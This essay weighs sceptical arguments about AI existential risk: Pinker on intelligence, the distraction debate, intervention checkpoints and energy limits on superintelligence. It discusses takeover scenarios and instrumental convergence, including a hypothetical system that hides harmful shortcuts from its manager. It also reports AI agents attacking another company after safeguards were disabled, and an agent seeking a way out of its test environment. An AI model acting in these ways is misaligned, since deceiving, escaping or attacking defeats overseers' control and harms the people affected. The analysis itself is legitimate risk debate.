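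The two sides agreed on more policy than their forecasts suggest. They said that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to limit what systems can do. AI 2027 accepts such limits for weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

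Both sides also agreed that rapid, secret improvement of AI inside one company would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Agreement from defenders of the bounded view is notable because this improvement would happen before the company released anything, so society's slow adoption of AI would not reveal it. Both sides therefore want companies to disclose their systems' latest capabilities and safety incidents quickly.

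## The case that the argument misunderstands intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow spread of AI to keep its harms within bounds. Steven Pinker thinks the fear of superintelligence starts from a mistake about what intelligence is, so his objection would hold however quickly AI spread.

In a passage of his September 2026 open letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He also thinks the wish to dominate comes from evolution and doesn't automatically accompany intelligence. His November essay opens with the kind of story he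 objects to, an ending of AI 2027 in which a superintelligence covers the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

### What Pinker concedes

Pinker thinks AI can be dangerous. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering to address these risks, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

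Unconstrained agents also worry many of the people Pinker criticises, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would fit the description. He disagrees with them about how bad things could get and what kind of remedy is needed. In an earlier exchange, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker reached the bounded view from psychology instead of economics. He compared AI's dangers to falls, fires and drownings, expected each danger to need its own combination of policies and patches, and doubted that any general theory of AI safety would help.

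### One quantity or many mechanisms

In a 2022 essay, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that is clever under professional rules may be foolish under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expects "just better and better gadgets", such as a good driver and a good translator, and sees no reason why the best driver should also be a good babysitter.

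Alexander replies without defining intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. His argument doesn't depend on a more philosophical account of intelligence.

He also criticises Pinker's forecasts. By 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had found that early models failed to add one trophy to two. Asked whether larger models would avoid such blunders, Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 added the trophies correctly, and OpenAI now claims that an unreleased model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. A year later a New York judge fined two lawyers over a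 brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

The failed forecasts count against using Pinker's definition to predict what AI will be unable to do, but they don't refute the definition itself. He had already written that even a model without the blunders wouldn't be approaching general intelligence, a phrase he considers meaningless. But he also thought the models lacked a mechanism they needed, a model of the world, and that huge amounts of training data could at best compensate for this. Whether the models acquired that mechanism or compensated for its absence, they improved much more than he expected.

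Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human level. That is true, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. In a sequel, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson gives a better reason to think it is. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all constrained the human brain, and evolution never optimised it for algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if a brain built under those constraints had reached the best performance that physics allows.

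This argument is about what is possible, and today's methods could still stall before reaching it. A model that learns mainly from human writing might have trouble going far beyond the people who wrote it, at least in subjects where answers can't be checked easily. In chess, where a program can play itself and see who wins, programs have surpassed the best human players. Business strategies can't be tested as quickly, so progress there could be much slower than in mathematics.

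### What a general factor shows

Pinker has long defended IQ research, which seems to conflict with his claim that intelligence isn't a quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise much of the variation in a single number called the general factor, or *g*. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g* shouldn't still be meaningful well beyond the highest human scores.

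In his answer, which Aaronson published in the sequel, Pinker compares *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better suspension and sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He adds that in the 1970s a few lines of code could beat everyone at recalling strings of digits, a standard part of IQ tests, but nobody would have trusted that program to drive a car.

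Alexander replies that the pattern extends well beyond people. He cites research that found something like a general factor in rats and primates, and similar work that included birds. He suggests that the number of neurons may largely explain differences between species. In AI, the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

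Test scores can produce a general factor even when no single ability underlies them. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3. The largest common factor then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ 10, or 37 per cent, of the variation, whatever causes the correlations. Now imagine a mind made of 1,000 small, independent mechanisms, with each test drawing on 300 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 90 mechanisms, so they will correlate at about 90 ÷ 300, which is 0.3 again. The tests therefore yield a general factor, although no part of this mind could be identified as its intelligence. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made essentially this argument in 1916.

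So Pinker can be right about mechanisms and Alexander right about correlations. A general factor shows only that abilities tend to rise and fall together in the group tested. The digit-recalling program demonstrates that they may not do so outside that group. The factor also has no natural unit. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, so an "IQ of 1,000" has no clear meaning.

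Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 is also a weak test. A comparison of phones from 2010 and 2025 would show strong correlations between camera quality, memory and battery life, because the later phones are better in all three. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time and built with similar amounts of computation, to see whether the best translators were also the best forecasters.

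A commenter on the forum post *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suspects that such a test would find little. The commenter argues that people have a general factor largely because their brains share nearly the same architecture, and that AI systems may have none apart from the amount of computation they use. That exception is, as the commenter says, a "huge caveat", because companies can buy more computation. If doing so improves many abilities at once, the absence of a deeper factor should give sceptics little reassurance.

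The commenter also thinks the case for concern is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities. That seems right, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a general factor, and developers could build the abilities it does require one at a time, since customers will pay for each of them. The correlations between abilities matter more for how much warning people get. If abilities develop together, a company that trains a model to do mathematics may find that the model has also learned to hack.

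Hanania, a political commentator who discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggests that long debates over *g* have primed people to imagine a single linear scale of intelligence for all species and machines. Whatever the reason, this is a bad habit. A calculator is far better than a chimpanzee at arithmetic but can't find food, so it isn't useful to ask which ranks higher.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of "intelligence"

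The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk from AI changes the meaning of "intelligence" between its two premises. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise needs *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have, because only a system with that kind would outdo people across the board. It includes the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis, the second premise, is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A machine with the general kind could reconsider its paperclips. A machine with only the instrumental kind couldn't, but then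 nothing shows that it would become superintelligent in the sense the first premise needs. Either way, the two premises don't combine into a sound argument. (Müller and Cannon still allow that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.)

The best reply is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Suppose a system is better than people at achieving goals in science, business, hacking and persuasion. To be good at persuasion, it has to understand what people value and why. Häggström's earlier point applies here, because the system could know all of that and have no motive to act on it. The first premise requires only this instrumental ability, since a system can outmanoeuvre people without sharing their doubts about what is worth doing.

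Müller and Cannon could answer that any system that capable could question its own goals. That may be true, but the system would need some standard to judge them by. A gambler who quits usually does so because he also wants something else, such as to keep his house. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would judge that goal by how many paperclips it led to, and would approve of it. Real systems learn from a wide range of human writing and may have several conflicting tendencies, so they might revise their goals. The revised goals could be better or worse than what their developers intended.

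The reply therefore defends the argument's logic, but it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Surprisingly, Pinker's 2022 essay supports the reply on this point, citing Hume for the view that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. That view is close to the orthogonality thesis, so the two best-known complaints about the concept of intelligence in this debate contradict each other on whether a clever enough machine would see that its goal was wrong.

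Conflating intelligence with power is a more damaging mistake. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh describes defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then being asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Trump's power comes mostly from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Conversely, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and lies in an unmarked grave.

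If intelligence means the ability to get what one wants, a superintelligence wins by definition, and we learn nothing about AI from saying so. If it means skill at science and reasoning, the argument still needs to explain how that skill turns into power. Dwarkesh expects this to happen through automated firms that beat everyone else in ordinary competition. That is not necessarily reassuring, because, as Carlsmith points out, artificial agents can form groups too. But people can refuse to fund such firms, buy from them or let them operate, as long as they recognise what they are dealing with.

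### Where more thought stops helping

Hanania and the economist Robin Hanson doubt that extra intelligence keeps bringing the gains that the concerned side assumes. Hanania argues that each increase in intelligence achieves less than the one before.

Aaronson's debate with Pinker contains a good test case. Aaronson had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say but think a thousand times faster. He thought that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If similar copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of others joined it, they would, in his view, soon dominate intellectual life.

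Einstein spent eight years, from 1907 to 1915, working on general relativity. The theory predicted how much the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight, which astronomers could measure only during a total eclipse, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. Rain and the outbreak of war ruined their early attempts, and they succeeded in 1919, about twelve years after Einstein began.

At a thousand times the speed, those eight years of thought would take three days. A total eclipse occurs somewhere on Earth about every eighteen months, so with clear skies the whole process would take at most about a year and a half. Thinking a thousand times faster would therefore make science only eight times faster. Speeding the machine up by another factor of a thousand would save less than three days, because the rest of the time is spent waiting for an eclipse.

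Pinker said in 2022 that speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. He also argued that speed is a poor substitute for judgement. If a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the number of possible theories. A machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, because ten doublings multiply the number of theories by 1,024. Aaronson objected that this missed his point, because he was imagining a sped-up copy of Einstein, which would already have Einstein's talent for skipping hopeless theories. He is right about that, but the copy would still have to wait for an eclipse to test general relativity.

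The example also gives some reason for concern. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein's equations accounted for the discrepancy without any new observations. Journals and databases may contain a great deal of similar evidence that nobody has yet made sense of. Speeding up physics eightfold would also be a tremendous change. And some work, such as hacking, involves hardly any waiting.

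Returns to intelligence diminish much faster on some routes to catastrophe than on others. In AI 2027, a dozen new biological weapons spread quietly, then kill nearly everyone when the AI system gives a signal. To be confident that the weapons would work, the system would presumably need to experiment on living tissue, and perhaps on people, which would take time and might attract notice. Pinker's argument makes that ending much less plausible as a plan worked out by pure thought, but it gives far less reassurance about hacking or fraud. An AI system could also win a conflict without knowing everything, because it would only have to do better than opponents who are guessing too.

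Hanson's main argument is that better thinking comes from accumulating many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which many organisations develop and trade, so no single project should suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. He made this case against Yudkowsky in 2008, and it fits the last few years fairly well, as several companies have stayed close together. But Hanson accepts that machines will probably overtake people at nearly all mental tasks eventually. His argument counts against a takeover by one machine that has secretly pulled ahead, but it is less reassuring about a world in which machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions.

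### Whether a machine needs a wish to dominate

The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that despots exist because natural selection shaped certain hormone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and that nothing similar has shaped computers. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints remarks from that year in which he described the whole discussion as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI.

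This is persuasive as an account of human ambition, since many brilliant people have no interest in ruling anyone and many tyrants have been mediocre thinkers. There is no particular reason to expect the same instincts in AI systems. Training can also be seen as a kind of selection, but developers keep the versions that score best on answers, code and completed tasks, whereas our ancestors competed with one another for mates and status.

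The usual reply is instrumental convergence. As the journalist Drew Clark puts it in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, a machine needs no desire for domination, only competence aimed at a goal. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), a forum copy of the exchange, were surprised that Pinker had argued about AI for years without addressing the idea. Another reader asked whether anyone outside the forum's circle considered it a core concept, which is a fair question about its popularity but doesn't bear on whether it is true.

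That does answer Pinker's evolutionary argument. In the AI 2027 passage that Pinker himself quotes, the system kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment". It shows no sign of enjoying power or wanting anyone's submission. Showing that machines lack an instinct for dominance therefore does not rule out the scenario.

However, Pinker has another argument, which instrumental convergence doesn't answer. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system which pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and put it in charge. The convergence argument assumes a system that pursues one outcome without limit, and describing what that system would do doesn't show that anyone would build it and give it power.

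A hospital might use either of two systems to shorten its waiting list. The first scores its plans purely by the length of the list, so it has reason to strike off patients who don't answer a letter within a day, and to keep the manager from finding out. The second learned from thousands of examples of decisions that good managers approved, and it weighs the patients' health, the staff's hours and the manager's instructions along with the length of the list. Instrumental convergence is a good guide to how the first system would behave, but a much weaker guide to the second. Pinker expects developers to build the second kind, while the concerned side expects them to aim for it but sometimes get something closer to the first without realising it.

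Pinker's word "stupid" doesn't settle this either. By his own definition, a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal, and the goal has to come from outside. The first system is stupid by the hospital's standards but may be very clever by its own, and making it cleverer would not give it the hospital's standards. Someone has to notice the mistake and correct it before the system has much authority. Pinker relies on developers and customers to do that, but he admits he didn't expect companies to be so reckless, which makes this harder to count on.

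## The case that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence are wrong about the future. Other critics worry more about the effects that warnings of extinction have now. They argue that these warnings draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, make AI developers look powerful, and let those developers decide who counts as an expert. Most of these critics also doubt the warnings, but their complaint doesn't depend on that doubt, since even a true warning can take time from a more urgent problem.

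### What the critics object to

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable those systems are. Two days before the interview, Donald Trump and leading technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards. Gebru says the companies want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

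The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She describes the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that keeps environmental damage and exploited workers out of view. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, raises a moral objection, quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that acting only once a threat reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that earlier harm to low-paid and marginalised people didn't matter. This is a fair objection to anyone who would wait until then to act, but not to someone who would act on both present harm and the risk of extinction.

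The complaint about expertise goes back at least to 2023. An editorial in *Nature* that year quotes Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, as saying that letters from industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". In 2026, Bender told Prospect much the same about the news coverage.

Knowing how to train a model doesn't tell anyone whether a new virus could reach every remote village. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate, and found that anyone trying to wipe out humanity by these means would face serious obstacles.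 Bringing in experts from outside AI made the danger look smaller, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects to describing AI systems as "going rogue". He explains that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. He thinks the word "rogue" moves the blame from the company to the machine. But even if OpenAI is responsible, it's still worth knowing that its agents attacked another company when they were able to.

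In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) turn the critics' view into advice that regulators should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how organisations actually build AI into their work.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made this case in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out formally:

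1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

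They then ask whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily, since money can go to both kinds of problem |
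| Executives dominate and seek self-regulation | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too | Doubtful. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates while playing risks down | It could |
| Companies frame debate around the future | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called his company's biased images "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature | Doubtful. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms |
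| Politicians legislate for future AI | Little evidence. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | Doubtful. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. They cite research suggesting that interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

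They are convincing about causes, especially those of the investment boom. But their evidence stops in 2024, and two of the effects have since become easier to see. The Los Angeles Times describes politicians rushing to propose limits on AI research in September 2026, and reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". The whistleblowers' complaint is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could talk freely about a future superintelligence while stopping its staff from reporting today's faults, which is roughly what the critics accuse the industry of.

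Growing interest in present harms does not show whether talk of extinction distracts from them, because that interest might have grown faster without it. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends four days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings it spends ten days, four of them on extinction. Present harms now get six days instead of four, so the warnings seem to have helped. But if ChatGPT alone would have led the committee to spend eight days on present harms, the warnings reduced that time by two days. To choose between these readings, we would need to know what would have happened without the warnings, and neither side has shown that.

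### What extinction headlines do to readers

Researchers can more easily test whether extinction warnings crowd out people's other worries. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses and then ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

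One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

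The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
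| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

So the headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, mostly without reducing their other worries. In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

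Only the second study's fall of 0.42 favours the critics, and it narrowly missed significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. Calculations from the published figures suggest that the true effect in the third study could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful conclusion than the paper's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she called the scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she had no evident wish to help the people who warn of it.

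The experiments can't show much about funding, lawmaking or the press. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger as serious, but foundations have limited money and newspapers have limited space. Laws may also depend on what a few dozen officials and their advisers read over several years, whereas the participants were members of the public who read five headlines. Testing the critics' claim about money would require following grants over time and estimating where they would have gone without the warnings about extinction.

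Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it haven't produced lasting public engagement, whereas concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings have probably distracted the public less than critics fear, but have also won less support for regulation than campaigners hope. But Trippenbach and colleagues were writing ten months before Coxon's resignation, which drew a much stronger political reaction.

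### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two other popular arguments that people can prevent disaster without much research into AI takeover. According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and gullibility. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, and doing so would also deal with any existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence.

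The July attack fits this argument well. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI lacked proper security and that its operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Better security might well have prevented the attack.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first step is either doubtful or uninformative. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. If failing to foresee that also counts as frailty, then every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the claim gives no guidance. They also think we may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. An engineer who has never considered that an agent might look for a way out of its test environment has less reason to check for a forgotten internet connection.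 The argument from frailty supports spending on ordinary security, but it doesn't show that research on takeover is unnecessary.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument lists points at which people could still stop a superintelligence. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. Pinker relied on the first of these when he wrote of an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" that the solution was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.)

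Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons, earn money on financial markets and hide copies of itself. They partly assume what they need to show, since they credit the system with nearly every skill from the start. The later checkpoints could work quite well against a system that is brilliant at hacking but poor at managing people. But they work only if someone is watching, and OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' attack until Hugging Face told it.

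Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and competitors would all have to hold back. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The heads of several companies did call for a slowdown in September 2026, which makes cooperation look a little less hopeless than it did when the paper was written. The argument shows that people would have chances to stop, but they might not take them.

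### Who gains from the warnings

Critics often treat the industry's stake in these warnings as a reason to disbelieve them. The Wire Science suggests that publicising a hypothetical threat costs developers much less than repairing the harm they already do. Warning that a product might end civilisation also makes it sound powerful, and so worth buying.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* answers that the warnings would be a "massive failure" as marketing, because they have led to calls for pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares. It adds that employees who speak out may gain book deals and podcast appearances, though that doesn't make them wrong. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence for either side, since companies list many dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves if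 investors sue.

The distraction argument can serve commercial interests too. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg making it when he was head of global affairs at Meta, which builds large AI models. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. If having an interest were enough to refute a claim, it would count against both Clegg and Uuk.

A speaker's interest in a claim affects how far we should take their word for it. If an executive would call his product a threat to humanity whether or not it was one, his saying so should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the danger. Giving up a job to speak is better evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't extend what the person knows. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, applies this distinction to Coxon, who can report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but is speculating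 about much of the rest. A speaker's motives don't affect an argument such as instrumental convergence, which doesn't rest on anyone's word.

The philosopher Huw Price criticised the *Nature* editorial for questioning the motives of scientists who warn about AI. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

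Price concludes that dismissing the danger from AI requires a much stronger case than keeping it under review. That seems right, because keeping it under review costs little. His rule is less helpful for dividing a large budget, where the good the money would do matters as much as the size of the disaster. Present harms have an advantage there, because a regulator can count the people a faulty system wrongly refused a loan and check a year later whether a new rule has reduced the number.

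## Whether energy costs rule out superhuman AI

Some sceptics think there is no need to settle what a superhuman AI would want, because running one would take more electricity than anyone could supply. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, Elon Musk's Colossus 2, had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts.

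The human brain produces human intelligence on 20 watts, so physics allows at least that much. People who say that energy rules out superhuman AI may mean that physics forbids it, which would eliminate the risk. They would then have to show that nothing can do much better than a brain.

They may instead mean that nobody could afford to run such a system on present hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concludes that stories of a robot takeover would be implausible if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips in a data centre to control it. At about 700 watts a chip, a million such robots would need 7 terawatts, nearly six times the generating capacity of the United States. If robots really needed that much power, Joseph's treaty would be premature, but Marta could go on funding research because hardware changes.

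The mildest version of the argument is that the need for energy slows AI development and makes it easier to detect. That would give governments some time and help them locate it, but it would not affect whether a capable system had the wrong goals.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures. They don't think it is impossible in principle, and suggest that machines built from organic molecules might manage it. They estimate the power it would need with what they call the Erasi equation (for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence"):

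E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power one human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. Their figure is 2.7 × 10¹³, or 27 trillion.
- G is the number of brains the system has to match. They use 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.
- s is the margin by which it has to beat them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

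Multiplying these gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. If the system has to beat only one brain, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times American generating capacity.

Stiefel and Coggan derived the huge value of f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to produce one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. They scaled the power up tenfold for a whole mouse brain and another thousandfold for a human one, which gave 2.7 gigawatts. They divided that by the human brain's 12 watts, then multiplied the result by 30,000 to bring the simulation up to normal speed.

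The paper miscalculates the ratio before the speed correction as 9 × 10⁸. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, so all the paper's results are about four times too high. Correcting the error barely weakens the energy argument, since beating one brain would still take about 200 times American capacity.

The choice of 8 billion brains matters much more. Stiefel and Coggan reason that people achieve things together, so a superintelligence would have to outdo the whole species. Grace made a similar point about the 100,000 people behind the Manhattan Project. But humanity never puts 8 billion brains to work on one problem, and a dangerous system would have to outdo only the people trying to stop it. Replacing 8 billion with the Manhattan Project's workforce cuts the energy estimate by a factor of 80,000.

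Their value for s weakens the sceptics' case. If a brain three times as large is what separates people from chimpanzees, then a comparable step beyond people would require only three times as much energy. The astronomical totals come entirely from the other terms.

Stiefel and Coggan add that general intelligence was a niche within AI research and wouldn't emerge by accident from work on sorting and classifying data. That description of the field was doubtful in 2023, and it doesn't support their case now that several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build general intelligence.

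### Whether a machine has to copy the brain

The equation assumes that an intelligent machine must do as much computation as a brain. Sandberg had already disputed that assumption in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had written in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity uses. He thought that brains were a trillion times more efficient than computers, and that computers would take about 120 years to catch up.

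Sandberg worked backwards from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. The average computer then used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation (a joule is one watt for one second), so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for a brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, puts today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule. At that rate, Krauss's computer would need 40 megawatts, or about 4 per cent of Colossus 2. This overstates the improvement, because it compares the best new chips, doing low-precision arithmetic, with the average machine of 2015. Even so, the result of Krauss's calculation changed greatly within ten years, although it was supposed to hold for a century.

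Sandberg's main objection is that the energy a task takes depends on how the system does it. A person might need an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A 100-watt processor that sorts the list in a ten-thousandth of a second uses a hundredth of a joule, about 7 million times less. So f is far below 1 for this task but in the trillions for simulating neurons in fine detail. There is therefore no single value of f to put into the equation, and simulating neurons is close to the worst case for a computer.

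Stiefel and Coggan anticipated part of this. They agree that a machine needn't reproduce a brain's exact structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They reject chess and the production of text as counterexamples because these are limited domains. They also say that a simplified imitation of the brain might cut the power needed by a factor of a thousand, but that this would reduce the problem without solving it. On their own numbers, though, that saving brings the one-brain case down to 970 gigawatts, slightly less than American generating capacity, and correcting their arithmetic lowers it to about 240 gigawatts.

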